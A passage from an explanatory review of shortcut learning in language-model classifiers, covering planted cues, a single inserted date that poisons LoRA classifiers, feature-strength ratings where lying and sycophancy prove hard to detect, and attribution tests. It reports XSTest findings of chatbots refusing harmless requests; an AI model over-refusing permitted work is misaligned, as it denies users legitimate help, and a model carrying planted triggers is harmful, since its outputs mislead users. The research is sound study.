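Singh concludes that a cue does harm when its direction aligns with the task direction, not merely when it is present. This would fit the image results well, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. With the speaker prefix at 99%, Llama's accuracy was still 30 percentage points lower on clean sentences than on sentences with the prefix. For a third shortcut, word overlap between two sentences, the gap was only 15 points. The prefix and word overlap also had similar deep-layer values in Llama during training, at roughly 0.09 to 0.15.

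The test sentences may explain much of the contrast between capitalisation and the prefix. The standard version of this dataset, SST-2, is in lower case, as positive sentences were in training. A classifier that relied only on capitalisation would therefore label every clean sentence positive and get about half of them right, close to Llama's 49.0%. Clean sentences have no speaker prefix, so the prefix cue doesn't bias predictions either way.

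The probes for the two sentiment shortcuts used only 100 sentences, and two probes fitted to so few examples can align somewhat by chance. Singh also used a single random seed for the main experiments. An appendix shows curves for three more seeds, but they are labelled "illustrative" in the plots.

### Penalising the angle

Singh then tried to reduce the alignment during training. After the first 50 steps, the method updated the two probe directions every ten steps, using a set of examples in which the shortcut didn't predict the label. It added a penalty to the loss when the last layer's vectors varied together along both directions. The table gives accuracy without the shortcut's help, again after training with the shortcut at 99%:

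| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |

The penalty helped with capitalisation and word overlap but not with the speaker prefix, as Singh had predicted. However, all four gains are exactly 10.0 percentage points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be unusual for separate training runs on different tasks. Another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

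The amount of training data may matter more than the penalty in some cases. With capitalisation as the shortcut, Llama's accuracy after ordinary training was about 20 points higher with the 10,000 training sentences used here than with the 2,000 used in the earlier experiments, which is twice the gain from the penalty. Gemma gained only one point from the larger training set.

### What "early-layer shortcut" can mean

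The term "early-layer shortcut" makes most sense as a description of where a cue becomes available. The weights in later layers determine how much the prediction depends on that cue. In text, a single-word cue is available early almost automatically, because the word's embedding already identifies it, and the classifier needs that information to interpret the word in context.

The image results may not apply to words, because the watermark had nothing to do with the object in the photograph, so Tsoy and Konstantinov's clean networks could learn to discard it. With five clean blocks, DeiT-Ti's output layer could not use the watermark even when it always identified the correct answer. The error on such images was 3.4%, the same as for a fully clean network, compared with 0.3% for a fully skewed one.

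The output layer of a text classifier may learn shortcuts more easily than that of an image network. In Chew and colleagues' experiment, the output layer of a frozen RoBERTa still learned the misleading link between "movie" and the label. The comparison isn't exact, since RoBERTa had never trained on reviews in which "movie" was unrelated to the label. Nobody has yet shown that the pattern in image networks, with encoding in one place and forgetting in another, also holds for words whose polarity depends on context.

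## How much do today's language models still depend on single words?

Most of the text experiments so far used BERT, GPT-2 or small Llama models. Newer models handle context better, but how much this helps depends on how people use them. If a developer fine-tunes a model on labelled reviews, or freezes it and fits a probe to its internal vectors, a biased set of reviews can teach a shortcut. A developer can also ask a large model for the sentiment directly. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving them product reviews and asking for a one-word answer. A model used this way has no labelled reviews to learn a shortcut from, though it may have learned shortcuts in its earlier training.

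### Fine-tuned models since BERT

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven types of shortcut in three datasets and fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on them. The simplest was the word "honestly". In Yelp reviews, they inserted it into none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star ones, and so on up to all of the five-star ones. The other types were:

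- any of fifteen phrases that mean roughly the same as "honestly"
- the name of a country or a city
- formal or casual language
- the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway
- which other aspect of a beer a review discusses, when the task is to rate how the beer feels in the mouth
- the reviewer's opinion of that other aspect

Each classifier was tested twice, once with a cue that followed the same pattern as in training and once with the pattern altered so that the cue was misleading. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell from 63.4% to 36.4% when "honestly" became misleading. On short comments labelled with one of four emotional states, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%.

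For the Llama models, the main measure was macro F1. It gives each label a score that combines how many of the classifier's uses of the label are right with how many of the label's texts it finds, and then averages over the labels. The table shows how many points each model lost:

| Shortcut and dataset | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly", Yelp | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
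| "Honestly", emotions | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Phrases like "honestly", Yelp | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| Country or city, Yelp | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual, Yelp | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Opinion of the aroma, beer | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The Llama models usually lost less than BERT. The most alarming loss, 56.2 for Llama 2 13B, is also one of the least reliable. It wasn't statistically significant, although much smaller losses were, so the results probably varied a lot. On the emotions data, the same model lost less than the other two Llamas.

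Place names hardly affected Llama 3. Phrases like "honestly" lowered its score by only 1 point on Yelp but by 19 on the emotions data, and it lost more than 20 points when the cue was formal language or an opinion about aroma. Zhou, Tang and colleagues suggest that better models may be more susceptible to subtle shortcuts because they can detect subtler features. A classifier that no longer depends on single words may therefore still depend on other irrelevant features.

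The topic of a review is one such cue. According to Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, earlier work found that a Llama 2 classifier trained on Yelp reviews linked food with positive sentiment. That work is Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. If $A$ is accuracy, its measure of bias for a topic is

$$\left(A_{\text{positive, with}} - A_{\text{positive, without}}\right) - \left(A_{\text{negative, with}} - A_{\text{negative, without}}\right)$$

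where "with" and "without" refer to reviews that do or don't mention the topic. A classifier that treats food as a good sign does better on positive food reviews and worse on negative ones, so its score is above zero.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had a bias for food of only 3.4 points on Yelp. The bias was still only 3.9 points after they removed every negative review that mentioned food. But in another set of restaurant reviews, the same filtering raised the bias from −0.7 to 14.9 points and lowered accuracy on food reviews from 74% to 58%. They report similar patterns for Llama 2. Masking the ten words most closely associated with food reduced DistilBERT's bias on Yelp from 3.4 to 2.0 points, so the shortcut wasn't limited to those words.

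### One inserted date

Developers now often fine-tune large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the pretrained matrices frozen and learns a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, where $r$ is called the rank. A higher rank allows a more complicated correction.

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, inserted a single date at a random place in every training text of one class. They then put a date into all 25,000 test texts. The classifier assigned 24,686 of them to the class that had contained dates in training. When they repeated the experiment with dates in the other class, 24,488 texts went to that class. The base model had split the same texts 14,003 to 10,997 between the two classes.

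This is an extreme case because the date predicted the label perfectly in training. The classifier saw no examples that would have taught it to ignore dates, just as a classifier trained only on film reviews sees no examples of unpredictable steering.

With a less consistent cue, the effect of rank depended on how much text the researchers inserted. When half the training samples contained a single inserted token, a higher rank made the classifier rely on it more. When the inserted tokens amounted to 10% of a text's length, a higher rank usually reduced that reliance. In the smallest model, the accuracy gap between texts with the cue and clean texts shrank from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64.

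For Llama 3 8B, the gap on film reviews was below one point at every rank. This doesn't show that the model relies little on the inserted tokens, because in these tests they pointed to the right class. A classifier that is already right on 96% of clean reviews can gain at most four points from such tokens, however heavily it relies on them. To measure how much the tokens can reduce accuracy, one would have to insert them into reviews of the opposite class.

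Size alone didn't prevent the problem, since a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points. Longer training reduced the gap in the smallest model but didn't close it. At rank 1, the gap was 20.1 points after 500 steps and 5.3 points after 30,000.

Mateos Salles and colleagues also had language models paraphrase the texts, which cut the success rate of the manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. But paraphrasing often kept words that fit naturally into a sentence. In eight cases where more than three-quarters of the inserted tokens survived, the manipulation still worked 62% to 85% of the time. The tokens in these cases included "Amazon" and "Einstein".

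### Which of two cues will a model learn?

A planted date competes as a cue with the meaning of the whole review. A 2026 study of feature strength tested simpler pairs of cues that were equally reliable in training. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, which it could do using either the language or the presence of code. They then gave it Spanish prose and English code to see which cue it had learned.

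The researchers used 37 features, each with two possible values. Some were single marks, such as the word "walnut" or a random string of characters. Others were properties of the whole text, such as its language or whether it was in capitals. A few were behaviours, such as lying or sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim). The features formed 663 usable pairs, and the researchers trained on each pair in both orientations (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which gave 1,326 contests. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages.

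The result of a contest between features $A$ and $B$ is the average log-odds, over the two new combinations, that the classifier follows $A$ and not $B$. The study found that this margin is roughly the difference between two fixed numbers:

$$D(A,B) = \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{2} \approx s_A - s_B$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the log-odds for the two combinations, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the features. Elo ratings in chess similarly predict the result of a match from the difference between the two players' ratings. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, the expected margin would be 5, and the odds that the classifier labels a text by its language would be about 148 to 1.

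To test the formula, the researchers estimated the strengths with one pair left out and then predicted the winner of that pair. They were right for 92.4% of pairs when they fine-tuned the model and 96.5% when they fitted a linear probe to it. The rankings were also consistent. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first almost always beat the third.

Language was among the strongest features, along with "leetspeak", in which digits replace some letters. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one test of emotional tone against lying, the fine-tuned classifier labelled an unemotional passage by its tone, with odds of about 270 to 1, even though every sentence in the passage was false. This is a problem for training lie detectors, because any accidental difference in style between the true and false examples may be easier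 to learn than the lying.

### Why a probe and a fine-tuned model disagree

For probes, the rating formula has a simple explanation. Let $\mu$ be the average vector of all passages, let $a$ be half the difference that feature $A$ makes to a passage's average vector, and let $b$ be the same for $B$. If the effects add up, the two training classes have the averages $\mu + a + b$ and $\mu - a - b$. A simple probe scores a passage by how far it lies from $\mu$ in the direction $a + b$. A new passage with $A$ from the first class and $B$ from the second has the average $\mu + a - b$, so its score is

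$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b) = \|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2$$

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the average vector further, and the margin is the difference between two numbers, one for each feature. Real vectors only roughly satisfy these assumptions, but in the experiments, how far a feature moved the average vector predicted its strength well.

In fine-tuned models, by contrast, many features, particularly the single planted marks, were much stronger than their effect on the average vector would suggest. The study's author couldn't establish why, but suspects that fine-tuned models use attention to pick up marks that occupy only a small part of the passage. The attention heads for actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues found would fit this explanation. One word changes the average of a long passage very little, but an attention head can copy information directly from that word. A probe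 on averaged vectors may therefore rely less on single-word shortcuts than a fine-tuned model does, and more on features that run through the whole text.

A feature's strength also depends on the layer. The language of the text was a fairly strong feature for probes on the early layers, much weaker in the middle and strongest near the end. Whether a text argues for a position peaked in the middle layers instead. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest features at every layer, so choosing another layer would not have produced a good lie detector from confounded examples.

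Instructing the model to classify by one named feature and ignore everything else worked much better for fine-tuning than for probes. It usually shifted fine-tuned models towards the named feature, including in most cases where they had favored a different feature without the instruction. It hardly changed a probe on the averaged vectors. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, the instruction also worked for harder features such as lying.

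Making the losing feature more intense had a similar effect. It moved the fine-tuned models by about 3.7 units of log-odds on average and the probes by 0.22. Clear wins in fine-tuned models had margins of 10 to 30, too large for the extra intensity to overturn, but it changed the winner in 58% of near-ties.

The researchers also added training examples in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the weaker one. The number of these counterexamples mattered more than their share of the training data. This differs from the theory for exclusive-or, in which the share of exceptions determines how far a shortcut can grow. When they added one of the two missing combinations in full, the classifier handled the other correctly in 69% of cases. The failures mostly involved behaviours such as lying, and occurred when the difference in strength between the features was above about 12.7.

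### How far to trust the ratings

The ranking was similar in four larger models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. But a single rating per feature can't explain every result. When mood and confidence were paired, the fine-tuned model learned mood if happy texts were confident and sad ones hedged, but learned confidence if the pairing was reversed. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of training runs produced a classifier that gave almost every text the same label.

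The author reports that AI agents did much of the work on the study and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it is more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The author's main concern is how the passages were generated.

The study is also limited as evidence about sentiment. Its cues were perfectly matched in training, which is rare in real reviews, and it didn't include a word whose polarity depends on what it describes. In a film review, the phrase "unpredictable plot" contains the word "unpredictable", so the two aren't separate features.

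### Frozen models in a new domain

*undertow*, an interactive web page about four sets of film and product reviews, compares a word-counting classifier with a linear probe on a frozen DistilBERT. It trains each on one set and tests it on all four. The probe was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the word-counting classifier on the set used for training and 3.5 points more accurate on the others. The probe's drop in accuracy from changing domains was 29% smaller, which implies a drop of roughly 6 points instead of 8. Pretrained vectors helped more in new domains than the usual same-domain test shows, but most of the drop remained.

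Some of that loss comes from a badly placed threshold. A classifier may rank reviews correctly from worst to best but set the threshold between negative and positive in the wrong place. Moving the threshold can correct this without retraining.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) tested frozen Qwen models on 20,000 Amazon reviews. Qwen's own answers were right for 92% to 95% of them. The researchers also trained a small classifier on texts from another source, using Qwen's margin between "positive" and "negative" and features that represent emotions. This classifier raised accuracy on the Amazon reviews by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

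However, the emotion features had no consistent advantage over a correction that used the margin alone. Such a correction can move the threshold but can't add new evidence from the review, so much of the improvement may come from a better threshold. The experiment measured accuracy over whole reviews, so it doesn't show how the models treated any particular word.

### Asking a large model

In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) compared large language models with naive Bayes, an old method that adds up a weight for each word and, in this version, each pair of neighbouring words. After training on 10,000 Amazon reviews, naive Bayes classified 88.2% of new ones correctly. Qwen3.6-27B got 97.8% on a sample of 500 without training for the task. Four larger models, with between 120 billion and a trillion parameters, got 97.4% to 98.0%.

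A model could score 98% on ordinary reviews and still make consistent mistakes on a rare word. The models may also have seen these well-known reviews and their ratings during pretraining.

Sada and colleagues also tested classifiers on financial news posts labelled as optimistic about the market, pessimistic or neutral. Naive Bayes got 81.7% right, while Qwen3.6-27B got 73.0%. Giving Qwen five worked examples lowered its accuracy to 70.6%, and a model with 397 billion parameters got 63.6%. Sada and colleagues describe these labels as resistant to shortcuts based on individual words, yet Naive Bayes, which relies mainly on individual words, did best.

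Naive Bayes had learned from labelled posts, so it had also learned where the labellers drew the line between neutral and optimistic. The large models had to guess where that line was, so this result doesn't show that they misread financial words. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 did far better on financial sentences in Bisharat and Hean's test, but that test included only sentences whose labels the experts had agreed on. Disagreement about the labels could therefore explain part of the difference.

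In another financial comparison, *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025), a Qwen model averaged 67% over several datasets without examples and 74% with three. FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, did poorly on text unlike its training data.

Large models have become better at connecting an opinion to the right target, which is necessary for interpreting "unpredictable". *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) used them to identify which politicians were criticising whom. In its example, "the ruling party suffocates the opposition-governed cities", weaker models often identified the opposition as the one doing the suffocating. By 2026, leading open models had largely stopped making this mistake. However, this task requires a model to identify who did something, not to judge whether a property is good or bad for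 a particular thing.

A literature search found no test of whether current large models correctly interpret words such as "unpredictable", whose polarity reverses between domains. The high scores on Amazon reviews make frequent mistakes unlikely for ordinary products, but they are indirect evidence.

The grammatical pattern of the instruction can also affect accuracy. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, asked several models to classify the sentiment of tweets, using instructions with different grammatical patterns. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o was right 69% of the time with patterns they counted as familiar and 36% of the time with other patterns.

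That difference is hard to interpret because the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its original wording. This definition partly accounts for the lower score on the remaining patterns. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they couldn't confirm that the model had trained on these instructions.

Their controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, an open model, on facts in which each type of relation, such as a city's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter version completed 94% of facts correctly with the usual pattern but only 40% with a pattern from another type of relation. Replacing important words with their opposites had little effect as long as the pattern stayed the same. In this case the model used the sentence's grammar as a shortcut and relied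 too little on individual words.

### Chess comments and harmless uses of "kill"

A word can also wrongly determine labels other than sentiment. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2021), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, ran two hate-speech classifiers on more than 680,000 comments from YouTube chess channels. One was trained on Twitter posts and the other on a white supremacist forum. The researchers read 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged and found that about 82% were not hate speech. Chess players constantly write about black, white, attacks and threats. On a racist forum the same words are often evidence of hatred, so the change of domain is much like the one from films to cars.

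The 82% figure covers only flagged comments, which were a small share of the total. It also describes classifiers more than five years old, so it doesn't measure how often current moderation systems make this mistake. But the experiments with inserted dates show that newer fine-tuned models can still learn to rely on a misleading word when their training data contains no counterexamples.

Chatbots have made a similar mistake when deciding which requests to refuse. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Llama 2 with its developer's standard instructions refused 38% of them outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6%. The researchers also included 200 unsafe requests, because otherwise a model that never refuses would get a perfect score.

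Those models are now several generations old. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 refused fewer than 1% of the harmless requests in its own tests. These requests were different from those in *XSTest*, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Particular words could also still cause unnecessary refusals even if the average refusal rate is low.

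## How can one tell whether a classifier relies on a word?

Averages can hide a problem with one word, so a developer who suspects "unpredictable" has to test that word directly. Two kinds of evidence are easy to get but don't show that the classifier relies on the word. "Unpredictable" may often appear with praise in the training data without the classifier learning to use that correlation. A linear probe may also find the word's polarity inside the network even if no later layer uses it.

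### Counting in two domains

The cheapest check needs only labelled texts from both domains. In the invented reviews, "unpredictable" has a log-odds weight of +1.39 for films and −2.20 for cars, a difference of 3.58. The counts are small, so we should ask whether chance could produce such a gap. Its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{40}+\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{45}} \approx 0.59$$

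The gap is about six standard errors, which is convincing even if we compare thousands of words. But the calculation doesn't involve the classifier. A classifier that reads "unpredictable" together with "steering" could handle both domains perfectly, so the counts only suggest which words to test.

A slightly better check is to look at the classifier's mistakes on anti-correlated examples. Ravuru and Srivastava use a check of this kind to screen suspicious patterns. Suppose a film-trained classifier labels as positive 18 of the 45 negative car reviews that contain "unpredictable" (40%), but only 46 of the 455 other negative ones (10%). This suggests that the classifier relies on the word, but reviewers who call the steering unpredictable may also be kinder about the rest of the car, which could explain the difference.

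### The substitution test

To rule out such explanations, we can change the word and leave the rest of the text alone. Take the car review "The dealer ignored my calls, and the steering is unpredictable." Suppose the film-trained classifier gives it a score of 0.39, or a 60% probability of being positive. When we replace "unpredictable" with "hydraulic", a plain description, the score falls to −1.00, or 27%. So "unpredictable" raised the score by 1.39 compared with "hydraulic".

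The choice of replacement matters. "Electric" would also plainly describe steering, but critics use it as praise, so a film classifier might respond to it too. Deleting the word avoids that problem but leaves a broken sentence, which can itself change the score. Joshi and colleagues suggest having a model such as BERT propose several suitable replacements. Averaging over them makes the result depend less on any one choice.

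We know that an increase of 1.39 is a mistake here only because we know that unpredictable steering is bad. Deleting the word from a favourable film review may lower the same classifier's score by the same 1.39, but there the word should raise the score. A deletion test measures whether the word affects the score, and a word like this should affect it. The size of the change doesn't reveal the mistake either. Removing the word from the car review would change the score of a classifier that interpreted it correctly by 2.20, so ranking by size would wrongly suggest that the better classifier was more likely to be at fault.

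What separates the two is whether the word's effect changes with its context. We therefore run the test in a film review as well and compare the effects:

| Classifier | Effect of the word on "plot" | Effect of the word on "steering" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the word alone | +1.39 | +1.39 | 0 |
| Uses the word and its noun | +1.39 | −2.20 | −3.58 |

The last column is the interaction term that an additive classifier can't represent. On film reviews alone, the two classifiers give identical results.

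As with any sensitivity test, a failure is hard to interpret because a zero in the last column shows that the classifier didn't adjust the word's effect but doesn't show why.

Writing such pairs by hand is slow. In *DoCoGen*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2022) built a program that rewrites a whole review for another domain. The program masks words typical of the old domain, and a language model fills the gaps with words suited to the new one. In one example, "The direction of this film is excellent" became "The service on this flight is excellent". They wanted extra training data, but the same texts could also serve as tests.

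To decide what to mask, Calderon and colleagues compute how strongly a word $w$ belongs to a domain $D$:

$$\rho(w,D) = P(D \mid w)\left(1 - \frac{H(D \mid w)}{\log N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of domains and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the word is equally common in all of them. The program masks a word if its score for the old domain exceeds its score for the new one by more than a threshold. It would mask "plot". "Unpredictable" occurs in 50 of the 1,000 invented reviews in each domain, so its entropy is at the maximum, its score is zero, and the program does not mask it.

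The result could well be a review that mentions unpredictable steering, which is the text we want. But the program is meant to preserve the label, so it would mark the review as positive, and a person would have to correct the label.

### Scoring every token

A substitution test needs a suspect. Attribution methods instead give every token in a text a score for its importance to the verdict. Four common ones work as follows:

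- The gradient method measures how sharply the classifier's score $s$ responds to a small change in a token's embedding $x_i$. One version, Grad-L2, uses the length of the gradient vector, so it has no sign.
- Gradient × Input multiplies that gradient by the embedding itself, which gives a positive or negative score.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from an uninformative input $b$ to the real one, and multiplies the average by $x_i - b_i$.
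- LIME hides random sets of tokens, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model to the results.

These methods can disagree completely. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review sentence in which the token "eastwood" got the highest score from Grad-L2, the lowest from Gradient × Input and LIME, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on the name could find support for either answer.

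To test which methods are reliable, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data, so they knew which tokens a method should identify. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts and labeled the copies according to those tokens, which made each training set 20% larger. In the simplest case, a single token determined the label. In another, the token determined the label only if a second special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

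They then checked that the classifiers had learned these rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, accuracy was at least 99.7%, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, so the planted tokens had to be the important ones. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for short sentences from film reviews. It compares BERT with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time.

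| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-L2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

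Grad-L2 was almost perfect for BERT but found only about half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Gradient × Input showed nearly the opposite pattern. Results also depended on the settings. The figures for Integrated Gradients use a mask or unknown-word token as the uninformative input. Using a vector of zeros instead lowered its result for single-token shortcuts in BERT from 0.71 to 0.29.

Each figure comes from one training run, and a made-up token that always determines the label is about the easiest target one could design. I think the table is a good reason to test an attribution method on the model at hand before trusting it, and a weaker reason to prefer Grad-L2 for later transformers.

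Even a perfect ranking would not answer our question. "Unpredictable" should score highly in "the steering is unpredictable" whether it pushes the classifier toward the correct negative label or the wrong positive one. Grad-L2 can't distinguish these cases because it has no sign. High scores for both "unpredictable" and "steering" are also little evidence that the two words interact, since the classifier might be adding their effects separately. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't reveal interactions.

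Another approach is to look for unusual attributions. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) did this for classifiers that take both an image and a text, comparing each input's contribution with what was normal for that model. A planted "Site:" line raised the text's average share from 41% to 73%. The method caught 73.8% of the planted text shortcuts with no false alarms, though the test groups were small. It needs a normal case for comparison, and there may be none if a classifier gives "unpredictable" the wrong sentiment in every car review.

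### Sorting important words across datasets

Attribution produces a long list of important words, most of which are reasonable for the classifier to use. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) tried to pick out the spurious ones automatically in three steps.

One method starts with the attention from BERT's classification token to each word in the last layer. It averages this attention over all the texts containing the word, makes the score positive or negative to match the classifier's prediction, and reduces the scores of rare words. It then runs the same classifier on a second dataset and looks for words that are important in only one of the two. This comparison should flag "Spielberg", which matters only for films, but not "good", which matters everywhere. It should also flag "ambitious", even though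 that word expresses a real opinion about a film. The last step therefore replaces each remaining word with synonyms and keeps the words for which accuracy changes most. In a complaint about a bread container, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

Three people judged whether each flagged word really determined the sentiment of sample sentences. This is the share of the top 50 words that they considered spurious:

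| Dataset | After finding important words | After comparing datasets | After trying synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The synonym step produced most of the improvement for films, but two-thirds of the final list were still false alarms. The kitchen list was easy because it consisted largely of brand names and utensils. The judges saw only each word and some sentences, so they could tell whether the word was irrelevant to the sentiment but not how the classifier used it.

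Comparing a word's scores across datasets can mislead when its polarity reverses between domains. A film classifier that always treats "unpredictable" as praise would give it similar scores in film and car reviews, so the word would pass as genuine. If the classifier correctly treated it as a complaint in car reviews, the signed scores would differ and the word would look suspicious. Using synonyms is also risky, since "surprising" and "erratic" are both close to "unpredictable" but suggest opposite opinions.

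Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, dispute the assumption that a classifier can safely rely on genuine sentiment words. They masked the least important tokens of a text one by one until the classifier's prediction changed, and noted which words had supported the original prediction. They then tested the classifier on texts from another source that contained those words. For a classifier trained on tweets and tested on Amazon reviews, the words they flagged included "worst", "poor", "Excellent" and "Perfect".

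The classifier called 97.5% of the Amazon reviews containing "worst" negative. Its F1 score on them was 25.4 points lower than on Amazon reviews in general. Haraguchi and colleagues think that it relied on one opinion in mixed reviews whose correct label was neutral. That is plausible, but they didn't change the word and check whether the prediction became correct. F1 may also be lower because these reviews are unusually hard to classify or have an uneven mix of labels. Their method does test for harm in the new domain, so it could catch "unpredictable" if labelled car reviews were available.

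### Following the label through attention heads

All these methods treat the network mostly as a sealed box. Eshuijs and colleagues used the circuit they had found for actors' names in GPT-2 to design an attribution method that looks inside, called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the attention heads whose output moves the logit difference by more than a threshold, and divides each head's contribution among the tokens it attends to:

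$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(\ell,k)\in\mathcal{H}} A^{\ell,k}_{T,i}\;\,(w_{\text{pos}}-w_{\text{neg}})\cdot\left(W^{\ell,k}_{VO}\,h_{\ell-1,i}\right)$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of selected heads, and $k$ indexes the heads in layer $\ell$. $A^{\ell,k}_{T,i}$ is the attention weight from the final position $T$ to position $i$. The matrix $W^{\ell,k}_{VO}$ maps the vector at position $i$ to what the head would output if it attended only to that position, and the output weights determine how much that would change the logit difference. For example, if a head gives an actor's surname half of its attention and the vector there would lower the logit difference by 4, that head contributes −2 to the surname's score.

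Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and Integrated Gradients by inserting either a "bad" actor's name or a random one into 1,000 positive reviews. A good method should give the "bad" name a higher score. They measured this partly by the AUC, which here is the chance that a "bad" name scores higher than a random one. HTA and LIME did about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients.

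The AUC ignores how wide the gap is, so they also used Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average scores divided by their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

HTA did better than LIME here. A wider gap makes it easier to choose a cut-off from a few examples, which are usually all a developer has. HTA also takes far less computation, since it needs one run of the model per text where LIME needed at least a thousand.

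HTA was designed for actors' names in GPT-2, so the comparison somewhat favours it. Across the reviews without planted names, the five top-scoring words per review included 29 common sentiment words for HTA, 29 for LIME and 16 for Integrated Gradients. HTA also picked out the "10" in "Rating: 4/10", where the rating becomes clear.

When the planted name was very rare in training, the most important head no longer distinguished it from a random name. However, there was little to detect, because with the name in 0.03% of the training reviews, a misleading "good" actor lowered the accuracy of three of the four classifiers by less than one percentage point.

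A more serious limitation is that HTA scores positions, and by the later layers a position can hold information about much more than its own word. A classifier may store its result for a whole sentence at the full stop, and HTA would then give the full stop a high score. In "the steering is unpredictable", GPT-2's vector at the last word can already include information about "steering", so a high score there may reflect a correct interpretation of the whole phrase. The sign of the score would help, since a positive score would mean that the heads treated the complaint as praise, but Eshuijs and colleagues used absolute values in their comparison.

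### Automating the search

Ravuru and Srivastava combined several of these ideas in UNMASK, a procedure that needs no human labels beyond those in the training data:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program removes faulty and duplicate patterns, and keeps those that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back.
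3. It applies the screen for anti-correlated examples described above.
4. GPT-4o edits each pattern out of real texts while trying to preserve the correct label. A different model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.

The last step is a substitution test. If $y$ is the label associated with the pattern, $x$ the original text and $x'$ the edited one, the effect is

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

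The pattern counts as a shortcut if $\Delta p$ is reliably negative and averages below −3 percentage points. In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 kept the right label. One full run cost about $10.

On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like SNLI, 625 proposed patterns were narrowed to ten. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "implies" by up to 15 points, and removing negation lowered that of "contradicts" by about 8. Three patterns that BERT used had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, although both models had trained on the same data, so counting words in that data could not have revealed the difference.

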